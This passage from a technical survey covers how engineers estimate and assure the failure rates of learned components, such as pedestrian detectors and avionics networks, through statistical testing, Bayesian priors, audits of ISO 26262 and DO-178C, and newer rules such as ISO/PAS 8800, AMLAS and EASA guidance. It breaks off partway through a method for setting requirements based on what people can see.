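The figure of 3/p holds only if the tests resemble real use. Engineers call the probabilities with which different inputs occur in use the operational profile. Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*, write the failure probability as a sum over all inputs x:

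p = Σ f(x) · O(x)

Here f(x) is 1 if the component gets x wrong and 0 if it gets it right, and O(x) is the probability of encountering x. The rate depends on both the component and the profile. Suppose a detector misses one pedestrian in 20,000 by day and one in 500 at night. If 1% of encounters happen at night, it misses about one in 14,000 overall and meets its limit. If its owners then use it for winter commuting, with 30% of encounters at night, it misses about one in 1,600, even though the network is the same. The cause is distribution shift, a difference between the data engineers tested a component on and the data it receives in use.

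Conventional software has the same weakness, and Littlewood and Strigini called it a truism that an operating system's reliability differs greatly from one site to another. Learned components are harder still to assess because nobody can list the inputs on which they will behave differently. *CUBICS* (Herd, Kelly and Trapp, 2026) therefore divides the operational domain into situations, such as rain at night with a strong wind, estimates a failure rate for each, and weights the rates by how often the situations occur. Applying this method to people in driving footage revealed weak spots and gaps in the data that a single overall rate had hidden. The method helps only with conditions that somebody has thought to record.

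Testers also have a good reason to depart from the profile, because they want to find faults. In *Towards Defect-based Testing for Safety-critical ML Components*, Sahu and Carlan (2024) added difficult images to the test sets of a stop-sign recogniser and a program that finds railway track. They counted the resulting drop in both components' measured performance as a success. The enlarged sets are better at exposing faults, but without further calculation the new figures do not estimate how often either component would fail in service.

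The tests must also be independent. SMIRK's detector processes ten images a second, or 30,000 in 50 minutes. If those images show the same few people on the same road, they amount to far fewer than 30,000 tests, because a detector that misses a man in a dark coat will probably miss him again a tenth of a second later. Counting encounters instead of images helps, but if engineers record 3,000 pedestrians ten times each, and the detector gives the same result for a person every time, they have only 3,000 tests and can claim no better than one miss in 1,000. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) drops the assumption of independence and includes a separate, unknown probability that one failure follows another.

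*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) points out that test results support a reliability claim only for the version that engineers tested. This is already a problem for conventional software, where a repair can introduce a worse fault than the one it removes. Littlewood and Strigini saw no way to gain confidence in the repaired program except another long run without failures. A programmer who changes one line can often work out which other parts of the program use the result, but retraining a network can change its answer to any input, including those it previously handled correctly.

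Developers of a detector can at least run the new version on their stored encounters with little effort. But if they retrained it on the misses from those encounters, the encounters are no longer a fair sample, and they need 30,000 new ones. Retesting a whole car is harder because its braking changes what happens next, and a recording of the old version doesn't show what would happen with the new one.

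Finally, testing needs a test oracle, which is whoever or whatever decides if each output was right. Butler and Finelli noted that checking an answer often takes far longer than producing it. Faster computers have since made very long simulated campaigns possible. Littlewood and Strigini observed that the main doubt then shifts from the number of tests to the test equipment and the oracle.

For a pedestrian detector, the oracle is usually a person who labels images, and people overlook some of the same pedestrians that detectors do. If the labeller overlooks half of the pedestrians that the detector misses, the campaign records only half of the detector's misses. A run of 30,000 encounters with no recorded misses then supports an upper limit of one miss in 5,000 encounters.

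Emergency brakes are also hard to assess because once the car brakes, nobody sees whether it would have hit someone. Analysts have to reconstruct what would have happened without braking, usually in simulation. Salako and Muhammad (2026) warn that the answer depends on the model. Their paper, *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, mainly studies logs that record a failure but not its type, so an assessor cannot tell a missed danger from a false alarm. They found that such logs can lead to dangerously optimistic claims even when assessors try to use them cautiously.

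### Testing dangerous situations more often

Most encounters in ordinary use are easy, and a tester learns little from another adult crossing an empty road at noon. Accelerated testing, which statisticians call importance sampling, draws the dangerous situations more often than they occur and corrects for it afterwards. If a test set contains input x with probability T(x) instead of O(x), the estimated failure rate over n tests is

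p ≈ (1/n) Σ f(xᵢ) · O(xᵢ)/T(xᵢ)

Each failure has a weight of O/T. If a situation is 50 times as common in the tests as on the road, a failure in that situation has a weight of one fiftieth.

Suppose 1% of encounters involve a partly hidden pedestrian at night, and the detector misses 1% of those pedestrians and no others. Its overall miss rate is then one in 10,000 encounters. A tester who samples 10,000 encounters at random can expect one miss and has a 37% chance of seeing none. Testing 10,000 encounters with partly hidden pedestrians at night would instead produce about 100 misses. Weighting each miss by 0.01, because these encounters are 1% of the total, gives an estimated overall rate of one in 10,000, with a relative standard error of about 10%.

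The saving depends on knowing where the failures are. Suppose instead that every test passes and the tester has no other evidence about the easy encounters. These make up 99% of use, so missing one in 9,900 of them would be enough to reach the overall limit. Ruling out that miss rate takes 29,700 tests on easy encounters, and ruling out a 1% miss rate among the difficult ones takes another 300. The total is again 30,000, and extra night-time tests do not reduce it.

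Accelerated testing concentrates on hard cases, so it requires a separate reason to believe that the easy ones are safe. Mechanical engineers often have one, because they know that more load or heat makes a part fail sooner. Littlewood and Strigini argued that software lacks such a stress factor, since its failures come from particular, non-obvious combinations of events. The method may suit a detector better than conventional code, because darkness, rain and distance usually make detection harder. But noise too slight for people to notice can make a network fail, so an image that looks easy to a tester may not be easy for the detector.

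The weights can be wrong too. If partly hidden pedestrians at night make up 3% of real encounters rather than 1%, the true rate in the example is three times the estimate. Developers have used importance sampling to test complete self-driving systems. In their 2026 review, Salako and Muhammad note that such approaches typically need validated simulation models, detailed failure data or a fully specified statement of prior belief.

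### Adding prior evidence

Engineers usually know something about a component before they test it. Bayesian statistics lets them express what they know as a probability distribution over the failure rate, called the prior, and update it with the test results. When failures are rare, the updated estimate depends heavily on the prior, and hardly anyone can justify a complete distribution.

Conservative Bayesian inference asks for less. In the version that Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, apply to self-driving cars, the assessor gives an engineering goal ε and a probability θ that the system already meets it. The assessor also names a rate below which no such system could go, because a tyre can burst even if the software is perfect. Very many distributions fit these statements, and the method uses the one that leads to the lowest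 final confidence. If all n tests pass, that worst case puts probability θ exactly at ε and the rest just above p, the limit the assessor wants to claim. Bayes' theorem then gives

confidence = θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ]

For 95% confidence, this works out at n ≈ ln[19(1 − θ)/θ] / (p − ε).

Zhao and colleagues used RAND's benchmark of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, with a goal 100 times lower. An assessor who is 90% sure beforehand that the car meets the goal needs 69 million miles without a death, instead of 275 million. One who is only 10% sure needs 476 million. For the pedestrian detector, with a limit of one miss in 10,000 and a goal of one in a million, the formula gives:

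| Prior confidence that the detector meets the goal | Encounters needed without a miss |
|---|---|
| 10% | 52,000 |
| 50% | 30,000 |
| 80% | 16,000 |
| 90% | 7,500 |
| 95% | 0 |

In the last row, an assessor who is already 95% sure needs no tests, so the conclusion depends entirely on whether that prior belief is justified. The method also cannot support a claim better than the goal, however long the testing lasts.

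A failure raises the required mileage more under this method than under the ordinary bound. To claim a rate of 4.12 deaths per billion miles after one death, the 4.7/p rule requires 1.15 billion miles, while Zhao and colleagues require 3.88 billion, even with 90% prior confidence. After a death, their worst case puts that 90% on an almost unattainably low rate. Even one death would be very unlikely at that rate, so the death is strong evidence against it.

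The same approach can carry evidence from one place or version to another. Suppose a car has driven 69 million miles in one city without a death, and its makers want to make the same claim for a second city. If they are certain that the second city is no more dangerous, they need no new miles. If they are 99% sure, they need 19 million. If they are 80% sure, they need 170 million, more than they needed in the first city, because they no longer start with strong confidence that the car meets its goal in the city where it is driving.

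More recently, *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) examined a move from winter to summer driving. With 90% confidence that summer is no worse, 1,000 winter scenarios without a failure could replace about 120 summer ones. The analysis kept the car's software fixed and left updates for later work. A developer who retrains a detector would have to defend the claim that the new version is no worse, and could not do so by pointing to code changes.

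For conventional software, assessors have several sources for θ. Engineers can read the code of SMIRK's brake controller, trace each line to a requirement and prove that the program meets its specification. A good record with the same development method helps less than people tend to think. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that a method that has succeeded in all n of its uses, with nothing else known about it, has a probability of (n + 1)/(n + 2) of succeeding again. Eight successes give 90%, but only if somebody has established that all eight systems reached the target, which takes the same enormous amount of operation for each system.

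A learned detector has fewer such sources because many of the usual methods need a specification or readable logic, though some of the process evidence still applies. Bensalem and colleagues add that assessors of conventional software can sometimes argue that a program may contain no faults, but that no one can argue this for learned components because their failures are too easy to find. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing the prior on simpler safety systems around the learned parts, which engineers can verify by conventional means. This works only to the extent that those systems do not fail on the same pedestrians as the detector.

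The number of tests needed for a given prior is the same for both kinds of software. Suppose two components have each passed 7,500 realistic tests. If engineers have good grounds for 90% prior confidence in one of them, they can claim that its failure rate is below one in 10,000. If the other is a network they know only from its test results, they can claim only a rate below one in 2,500.

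## Audits of conventional methods against learned components

Much of assessors' prior confidence in conventional software comes from the methods that safety standards prescribe, such as inspections, tests against requirements and coverage measurements. Several groups have checked a standard item by item to see which of these methods engineers can still use on a trained network. The most detailed audit covers car software. The aviation audits contain fewer numbers, but an aviation regulator has already agreed on a way to certify a neural network.

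### The 83 methods in ISO 26262

Salay and Czarnecki audited the 83 software development methods in Part 6 of the 2011 edition of ISO 26262, which ISO replaced in 2018. Thirty-two are good practices in notation, design and coding that should prevent faults. Fifteen verify a design or its code against the requirements, 26 concern testing, and ten help a running system detect or survive faults. The standard rates each method as highly recommended, recommended or neither for each integrity level from A to D.

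Learned components put two obstacles in the way. They usually have no complete specification, and people usually cannot read the trained model, which Salay and Czarnecki call non-interpretable. For every verification and testing method, they judged whether engineers could still use it if only one of these obstacles was present. They then turned the judgements into a score for each integrity level a:

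S(a) = Σ C(m) · R(m, a) / Σ R(m, a)

Both sums run over all methods m of one type, verification or testing. R is 2 if the standard highly recommends the method at that level, 1 if it recommends it, and 0 otherwise. C is 1 if engineers can still use the method and 0 if they cannot. The score is therefore the share of recommended methods that are still usable, with highly recommended methods counting double.

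The ratings for four ways of handling errors are enough to show the arithmetic. At level D, static recovery and error-correcting codes have one point each, while graceful degradation and independent parallel redundancy have two each, which makes six. If engineers could not use parallel redundancy, they would keep four points, so S(D) would be 4/6, or 0.67, although three of the four methods remain. At level C redundancy has one point out of five, so S(C) would be 0.80. At levels A and B it has none, and the score would stay at 1. The average over the four levels is 0.87. (Salay and Czarnecki in fact consider redundancy usable for learned components.)

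Their averages for the methods they did score are:

| Obstacle | Verification methods that remain | Testing methods that remain |
|---|---|---|
| No specification, but a readable implementation | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| A specification, but an unreadable implementation | 0.26 | 0.97 |

The standard deviation across integrity levels is at most 0.03, so the losses are about the same for low-risk and high-risk functions.

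Most pedestrian detectors have neither a specification nor a readable model. Salay and Czarnecki did not score this combination, but their figures limit how many methods can remain. A method that works in this case must also work when only one of the two is missing, so at most 0.26 of the verification methods remain. For testing, the missing specification removes 0.48 of the methods and the unreadable model removes 0.03, so between 0.49 and 0.52 remain, depending on how much the losses overlap.

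Engineers who can specify an unreadable network regain nearly all the testing methods, but still have only a quarter of the verification methods. To use more of those, they must make the network readable. So, at least under ISO 26262, work on specifications and work on interpretability can't replace each other.

The two decimal places suggest more precision than the scores have. The scores rest on yes-or-no judgements by two researchers, who printed only a sample of the ratings, so readers cannot recompute the result. The weights of one and two are a convention. More seriously, the score measures how strongly a committee recommended a method, not how many faults the method finds. It would be the same whether the lost methods seldom find anything or include code inspection that would have found most of the faults.

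### What the clauses demand

Many of Salay and Czarnecki's detailed verdicts are neither yes nor no:

| Methods in Part 6 | Use on a trained network |
|---|---|
| Coding guidelines (8), such as strong typing and naming conventions | They address programmers. Three of them could make a model easier to read |
| Design rules for units (10), such as no recursion and few pointers | They fit badly, and nobody has agreed on replacements |
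| Error detection and handling (10) | Mostly usable, but plausibility checks reach only as far as the partial specification |
| Unit tests (5) | Interface and resource tests work as before. Tests against requirements reach only as far as the partial specification |
| Structural coverage of units (3) | Not directly usable. Researchers have proposed substitutes for networks |
| Verification of units (8) | Walk-throughs and inspections need a readable model. Proof and static analysis for networks were at an early stage in 2018 |

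One clause conflicts with machine learning even where the testing method still works. It requires unit tests to show that the component provides its specified functionality. Salay and Czarnecki take this to mean that engineers must treat every failure on the test set as serious and assess it, whatever the integrity level. That is reasonable for hand-written code, because a programmer can correct the code when a known input gives a wrong output. Engineers accept a low but non-zero failure rate in hardware because they cannot eliminate random faults. A trained network nearly always fails on some of its test images. SMIRK's targets allow it to miss up to 7% of pedestrians within 50 metres, so a test with 10,000 such pedestrians could produce 700 misses to examine.

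Salay and Czarnecki amended three of the standard's requirements and proposed twelve new ones. Several of the new requirements cover the data and how developers split it. Others require developers to choose the most readable type of model that can do the job, and to justify any less readable choice in the safety case. Developers must show that every feature the model uses has a causal connection with the output. For example, a detector must not rely on the average brightness of an image, even if brightness is correlated with the presence of pedestrians in one data set. Engineers must also establish why a test passed. A detector that passes by recognising the zebra crossing instead of the pedestrian will miss the same person further along the street.

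These requirements address real failures, but a deep network learns its own features, and developers can examine them only with explanation tools. A common type highlights the pixels that influenced an answer, and another generates a justification like one a person might give. Salay and Czarnecki reject this second type as evidence because it does not describe how the model reached its answer. Their proposals therefore move part of the problem from the network to the tools that explain it.

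Where developers cannot achieve enough rigour, Salay and Czarnecki rely on the architecture around the network. In a gated architecture, ordinary code classifies the images that the partial specification is enough to decide, and the network classifies the rest. In a safety envelope, ordinary code provides the whole safety function, and the network only improves performance within the envelope's limits. The envelope removes the learned component from the safety argument, but it requires a safety requirement that ordinary code can meet. The gate works for more functions, but training the network cannot correct a mistake in the partial specification. If the rule counts mannequins as pedestrians, the car will brake for them however the network is trained.

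Practitioners in the Swedish car industry reached a similar verdict on ISO 26262. In *Safely Entering the Deep*, Borg, Englund and colleagues (2019) combined a literature review and a survey with monthly workshops, held in a project with Volvo Cars, the truck maker Volvo and two engineering firms. They concluded that the standard "largely contravenes the nature of DNNs" (deep neural networks), and gave its clauses on code inspection and structural coverage as examples. They also noted that the standard already makes partial exceptions for model-based development, so an exception for learned components would not be the first. The workshops collected opinions and did not test how well any method works. Borg and colleagues recommended that carmakers learn from aerospace, where engineers were then discovering the same gaps.

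### Audits of the aircraft software standard

DO-178C, the main standard for aircraft software, sets objectives, whereas ISO 26262 lists methods. The number of objectives that apply depends on the software's design assurance level, which runs from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to D, where the consequences would be minor. (Software at level E has no effect on safety.) Developers must meet 71 objectives at level A and 26 at level D.

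Two industry groups examined whether a learned component could meet the requirements of traditional development assurance. *AFE 87* (Redman, Ward and Carrico, 2020) reports on a project that Collins Aerospace led for a research consortium. A joint committee of the standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE then published a gap analysis, *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (SAE International, 2021), usually known as AIR6988. Both groups concluded that traditional development assurance was not sufficient on its own, according to *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, 2025), which compares the American and European rules.

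The main difficulty is traceability. With ordinary avionics software, a reviewer can trace a line of code to the requirement it serves. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation by the same committee, contrasts this with a neural network, whose low-level design is generated by a machine and has no direct link to the function's requirements. Coverage measurements also lose their value. Bezzecchi and colleagues note that nearly any input exercises every neuron to some degree, so a single test case can achieve 100% coverage.

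AIR6988 lists concerns rather than counting surviving objectives, and it carries weight because the committee that agreed on it includes manufacturers, authorities and universities. A later American report, *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), evaluated general verification and validation methods and recommended new standards and certification processes for AI. It gives a larger role to run-time assurance, in which a separate mechanism monitors the component in flight and limits the harm if it behaves incorrectly. The report appeared in June 2026, but the work behind it ended in September 2024, so it does not assess the rules that regulators have drafted since the work ended.

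Other engineers have found that learned components can meet DO-178C where the stakes are low. *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications* (2022) analyzes level D and concludes that developers can satisfy its objectives despite major incompatibilities. At level D, developers mainly have to show that the software meets its high-level requirements. Most of the objectives that a network cannot meet, such as those on checking source code against a detailed design and on structural coverage, begin at level C.

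*Runway Sign Classifier* (2023), a sequel, extends the argument from level D to level C. It describes a system that reads airport signs and compares it with 23 objectives that apply at level C but not at level D. The 23 exclude objectives on planning, quality assurance and writing source code, which the developers considered no harder to meet for a network than for other software. The developers met 14 of the 23 directly. They covered another four, which concern tests of the compiled program, by testing the network model, and justified the last five by the architecture.

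Nine of the 23 objectives needed a substitute, and five depend on two dissimilar networks that check each other. If each network misreads one sign in 100 and their errors are unrelated, both misread the same sign once in 10,000. If one network also misreads a tenth of the signs the other misreads, the rate is one in 1,000. Butler and Finelli objected that the errors of separately written programs may be related, and the objection also applies to two networks that learn from similar pictures of dirty or half-hidden signs.

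The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has since agreed on how to certify one network at level D. Collins Aerospace developed a function that recommends a cruising altitude to the pilot, using a compact neural network in place of an algorithm that needed much more computing. Collins gave the FAA a description of the network and its operational domain, the training data and procedure, and test results. The two then agreed on a means of compliance, which the FAA approved in an issue paper, the document it uses for questions that existing rules do not cover. Bezzecchi and two colleagues, including Cofer of Collins, present the project as proof that novel algorithms can be approved through existing processes.

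Unlike a pedestrian detector, the cruise-altitude network replaces an algorithm that can supply the right answer for any input. Testers therefore have an oracle that needs no human labels, and the component has hardly any specification gap. In Salay and Czarnecki's terms, it has a specification but an unreadable implementation, the case in which 0.97 of the testing methods remain. The approval shows that a regulator will accept a network's unreadable weights if a mistake has minor consequences, but it is little evidence about how a regulator would treat a component whose required behaviour nobody can write down.

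### Rules written for learned components

Since these audits, standards bodies and regulators have written rules for the parts of development that the older standards leave out. The new rules supplement the older standards. They keep hazard analysis, integrity levels and whole-system testing, and add requirements for data, training and the trained model.

In December 2024, ISO published ISO/PAS 8800 on safety and artificial intelligence in cars. It is a publicly available specification (PAS), which ISO can issue faster than a full standard. It applies alongside ISO 26262 and ISO 21448, and covers harm from an AI component's poor performance as well as from faults in it. Developers have to derive safety requirements for the component, specify and check the data, verify the result, monitor it in use and present an argument that it is safe. The document does not set a maximum error rate for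 detectors. ISO is also drafting a more general text, ISO 22440, on functional safety and AI systems. ELISA's *AI-based Tooling* (2026), slides from a project on the use of Linux in safety-critical systems, mentions an appendix to that draft on classifying and qualifying AI tools, which engineers increasingly use to write and check ordinary code too.

Researchers at the University of York published AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems) in 2021. Its six stages cover the scope of the assurance, the safety requirements, the data, the training, the verification and the deployment. At each stage, engineers produce evidence and fit it into a template for part of the safety case. SMIRK's developers followed AMLAS and based their safety argument on the 34 items it prescribes. AMLAS has four criteria for data: relevance, completeness, accuracy and balance. SMIRK's developers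 had to define each one for pictures of pedestrians on a country road.

Engineers who follow ISO 26262 can demonstrate assurance by pointing to the methods they used, while those who follow AMLAS must explain why their evidence supports a claim. This lets a reader see which claims have weak support, although a well-structured argument may still contain a weak claim. AMLAS requires developers to justify the completeness of their data, but it gives no way to derive how many children or wheelchair users the data should include.

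The European aviation safety agency, EASA, built its guidance around learning assurance. This means the planned steps that give adequate confidence that developers have found and corrected errors in the learning process, and that the component meets its requirements and copes with new inputs. EASA worked on the idea with Daedalean, a Swiss company that develops vision systems for aircraft, in two joint projects in 2020 and 2021. EASA's process is W-shaped. Engineers first complete a V for the learning, in which they specify the data, train the model and verify it. They then put the trained model on the aircraft's computer and follow the upward half of the ordinary V, verifying first the single item and eventually the whole system.

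Developers often compress a network to fit it on a small computer, which can change some of its outputs. EASA's guidance therefore requires them to document every such conversion and show that it does not degrade the model's behaviour. Applicants must also document how they collected, labelled and divided the data, and keep enough records to trace any version of the model back to its data and training runs.

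EASA also wants quantifiable bounds on generalisation, a limit on how much worse a network may perform on new inputs than its measured results suggest. One simple bound comes from Hoeffding's inequality. If a network has an error rate e on n independent test inputs that it has never seen, then with 95% confidence its true error rate is at most

e + √(ln 20 / 2n)

With 10,000 test images, the second term is 0.012, so a measured miss rate of 7% supports a claim of at most 8.2%. The formula holds for a network of any complexity, but only if there is no distribution shift. EASA commissioned the MLEAP research project to look for practical ways of showing generalisation, data completeness and robustness.

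The committee behind AIR6988 is drafting the corresponding industry standard, ED-324/ARP6983. It uses the same W, and its basic unit is the "machine learning constituent", a bounded set of models together with the data processing they need. The draft covers only supervised learning that ends before the system enters service, and only up to level C, so developers cannot use it if the hazard analysis calls for level A or B. The first ballot within SAE drew about 1,800 comments.

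On one slide, SAE International and EUROCAE treat a deployed model as ordinary software, which is either correct and qualified or incorrect and not qualified. They also equate safety in machine learning with meeting performance thresholds and accepting errors. The two statements are compatible only if "correct" means that a model meets its threshold. That definition is workable for certification, but it replaces a specification with a permitted error rate.

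By late 2026 much of this work was still in draft:

| Document | What it covers | Status |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/PAS 8800 | AI in production road vehicles | In use since December 2024, not yet a full standard |
| AMLAS | Learned components in autonomous systems | In use since 2021, voluntary |
| EASA's NPA 2025-07 | Detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, in response to the EU's AI Act | Proposal of November 2025, still a proposal in September 2026 |
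| EASA's Concept Paper, Proposed Issue 03 | Adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and advanced automation to earlier guidance | Proposal of June 2026, open for comment until 12 August |
| ED-324/ARP6983 | Supervised learning up to level C, in aircraft and air traffic management | Draft, with publication planned for the end of 2026 |

The dates for the two proposals come from a paper for Asian and Pacific aviation authorities (EASA, 2026) and from the agency's announcement of the new issue (EASA, 2026), which describes it as the last concept paper planned in the current roadmap. The committee had aimed to publish ED-324 in June 2026, but ELISA reported that by that month it had moved the date to the end of the year. Applicants cannot rely on the draft in the meantime, although EASA already approves projects case by case based on its concept papers.

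### Extending the old process or adding a new one

The European and American regulators, EASA and the FAA, agree on the gaps, but EASA writes guidance before it approves applications, while the FAA starts from applications and writes general rules later. The FAA's 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* directs developers to existing processes except where these are clearly inadequate. It also separates "learned" AI, whose parameters stay fixed after training, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing in use, and limits initial approvals to learned AI.

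The two positions largely overlap in practice. Both agencies begin with low-risk functions and fixed models, and neither lets developers lower a network's assurance level just because it is a small part of a larger system. EASA will not initially accept learned components at level A or B, citing the lack of operating experience and of accepted assurance techniques.

The amount of testing required puts the boundary in about the same place, between levels C and B. For large aircraft, regulators allow the failure conditions associated with level C at most once in 100,000 flight hours, and those associated with level B at most once in ten million. By the 3/p rule, showing these rates from failure-free operation takes 300,000 and 30 million hours. A fleet of 100 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would need one year for level C and a century for level B. DO-178C does not assign a failure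 rate to software itself, so applicants do not have to make this calculation. But an assessor who distrusts the process evidence for a network has little besides test evidence to rely on, and above level C there is not enough of it.

The FAA's more basic objection to ED-324 is that the draft emphasises the development process instead of the finished model. The FAA wants applicants to define requirements for six characteristics of each trained model and present evidence that the deployed system meets them: the precision of the model's output, its behaviour inside and outside the operational domain, its expected error, the statistical confidence in its output, its sensitivity to small changes in the input, and the completeness of the data. EASA worries that the standard will come too late for the rules it has to write under the AI Act.

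The FAA's objection is strong. Safety engineers trust a rigorous process for conventional software because they have decades of experience with the programs it has produced. They have no such record for learning assurance, so a developer who has met every objective on data and training has shown diligence, but the failure rate is still unknown. Measuring the finished model closes only part of that gap, because someone still has to check the process the developers used to choose the test data.

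Bezzecchi and colleagues, who work for two helicopter makers and an avionics supplier, think the main danger is that developers will have to certify everything twice. They recommend that both agencies adopt ED-324 once it is ready and recognise each other's findings. This would save their employers money, but they also have a safety argument, since some of the functions they hope to certify would help crews find casualties or avoid obstacles in poor visibility.

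A third option would replace the lists of objectives with an argument. The FAA and NASA have been considering three "overarching properties" as an alternative for software that existing standards do not suit. Intent means the developers have correctly defined what the product should do. Correctness means the product does it under foreseeable conditions. Innocuity means anything else the product does has no unacceptable effect on safety. For a learned component, innocuity is probably the hardest to show, because training produces much behaviour that nobody specified.

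Paul, Prince and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System*, tried this approach for the FAA on a system that keeps an aircraft on the centre line of the runway after touchdown. Networks estimate the aircraft's position and heading from three cameras, and the flight management system and autopilot steer. They assumed level A for research purposes. The GE team chose the example with a scoring system that weighted publishability nine times as heavily as criticality. They produced structured arguments and found the approach promising, but said it needs further work. Nobody has certified a learned component at level A in this way.

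### Component tests and systems of agents

Paul and colleagues also argue that analysing a model in isolation is not enough for safety-critical aircraft. Whether a two-metre error in the estimated position matters depends on what the flight management system does with it and whether estimates from the other cameras differ. A safety argument has to connect the network's properties to hazards of the whole aircraft. Their runway system still has a fixed structure, in which engineers know what each part receives and passes on.

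The audits and most of the new rules depend on such a structure. Salay and Czarnecki excluded systems that learn the entire path from sensor to steering, and an ED-324 constituent must have a defined boundary. A boundary is harder to draw around AI agents, which are language models that choose their own steps, operate other programs and hand work to one another. Regulators have only begun to look beyond supervised learning. EUROCAE's *WG-114*, the web page of its AI working group, gives June 2027 as the target for a gap analysis of reinforcement learning, and EASA put large language models on the programme of a September 2026 conference.

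Component tests are still of some use in a system of agents. Engineers can use conventional tests to check specified behaviour, such as whether a payment program rejects an amount above the limit, a filter blocks a forbidden command, or a model returns its answer in the right format. They can also measure how often an agent completes a single step, but this is a poor guide to how a long task will go. If each of 200 steps succeeds 99.9% of the time and nothing corrects an error, the whole task succeeds only 82% of the time. The success rate is higher if the agents notice and repair their mistakes, but if one mistake misleads the agents that follow, the damage may be worse than a failed task. Engineers cannot distinguish these cases by testing single steps.

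The operational profile is also a problem because each agent's inputs are largely the outputs of the others. When developers update one agent, they change the inputs of all the rest and can no longer rely on the failure rates they measured before.

Harm can also arise when every part works as specified. Suppose one agent in a hospital may read patient records and another may send email. Each passes its own tests, but together they send a record to the wrong person. Testers can find this failure only by running the agents together on tasks where it might occur. Alternatively, engineers can specify what must never leave the system and use ordinary code to check every outgoing message for patient data.

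## Experiments on requirements and tests

Experiments can settle some questions that arguments and audits leave open. Researchers have retrained one network dozens of times to see how much of its behaviour the training data do not determine, and have counted the faults that different kinds of test find. Most of these experiments measure wrong answers on images. A few measure unsafe driving in a simulator, and hardly any measure harm to people when the software is in use.

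### Retraining the same network

Training starts from random parameter values and usually takes the examples in random order. A number called the seed fixes these random choices, and engineers seldom care which seed they used. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues tested whether the seed matters in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020). They trained ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, 50 times on a large collection of labelled photographs called ImageNet, changing only the seed. They also took BiT, a larger network already trained on another collection, and repeated its final training on ImageNet 30 times from different random starting values.

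They then gave the networks stress tests, which are test sets built to probe a particular behaviour. One, ImageNet-C, degrades ordinary test photographs with effects such as blur. Another, ObjectNet, shows familiar objects in unusual places and positions. The table gives average accuracy, with the standard deviation between networks in brackets. The ImageNet-C figures are for its strongest setting.

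| Test images | ResNet-50 (50 networks) | BiT (30 networks) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet photographs | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0% (0.7) | 51.5% (0.8) |
| Altered brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

The 50 ResNet-50 networks had almost the same accuracy on ordinary photographs, but on pixelated ones most scored between 15% and 25%. Accuracy on ordinary photographs did not reliably predict which networks would do better on the pixelated ones. The networks also differed more than their average accuracies suggest. On average, two of them gave different answers for 16% of the ordinary photographs and 51% of those in ObjectNet.

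D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many networks that do equally well on held-out data. They illustrate this with a simple model of an epidemic, in which β is the rate at which infected people pass on the disease and D is the number of days they stay infectious. Infections at first grow at the rate β − 1/D, so early case counts determine this difference but not β or D individually. The rate is 0.2 a day both when β = 0.3 and D = 10 and when β = 0.7 and D = 2. Both versions fit the same early data, but at the peak of the epidemic, 30% of the population is infected at once with the ten-day illness and less than 5% with the two-day illness.

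The effect also appeared in networks meant for clinical use. The same team trained a detector of diabetic eye disease ten times and tested it on photographs from a type of camera missing from the training data. The networks' scores varied more on these photographs than on the standard test set, a difference that chance would produce less than 1% of the time. Ten versions of a skin-disease classifier also seemed to differ in accuracy on one skin type, but the team treats that result as exploratory.

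Underspecification differs from a shortcut that improves accuracy on the training data. Other researchers had found a skin-cancer classifier that relied on the ink marks doctors draw around suspicious spots. Any network trained on those pictures can improve its accuracy by using the ink, so changing the seed would not help. Engineers can use this difference as a simple diagnosis. If ten pedestrian detectors retrained with different seeds all miss children, the fault probably lies in the data or the type of network. If only some of them do, the data are compatible with both behaviours, and the engineers need a further requirement to choose between them.

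A retrained network therefore needs to be tested again even if the data and code are unchanged. Training many networks and keeping the best one helps only a little. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the best of 50 ResNet-50 networks would recognise about 25% of the pixelated photographs. Engineers would then need fresh images to measure that network's performance fairly. BiT gained far more from its size and extra data, though its versions still varied. These experiments tested image classifiers from 2020 on severely distorted images, so the figures do not measure how much two pedestrian detectors would differ on a road.

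D'Amour and colleagues recommend testing explicitly for every required behaviour that held-out accuracy does not guarantee. In *Capabilities for Better ML Engineering*, Yang, Brower-Sinning and colleagues treat such behaviours as soft specifications. For example, a requirement to recognise pedestrians in wheelchairs becomes a set of test images on which the detector's failure rate is measured, and a single miss does not make the detector defective. In a preliminary experiment with 100 retrained text classifiers, Yang and colleagues found signs that such tests can reflect how well a network copes with new data.

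### Requirements based on what people can see

A failure rate for spoiled images is of little use until someone decides how spoiled an image may be. Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022), in *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, let people set the limit. If a change to an image does not affect a person's answer, it should not affect the network's answer either. Applied to a pedestrian detector, their method has five steps:

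1. Choose a change that could lead to a hazard, such as a camera that drifts out of focus. Hu and colleagues chose theirs with CV-HAZOP, a checklist of what can go wrong in computer vision, and kept 954 of its entries as relevant.
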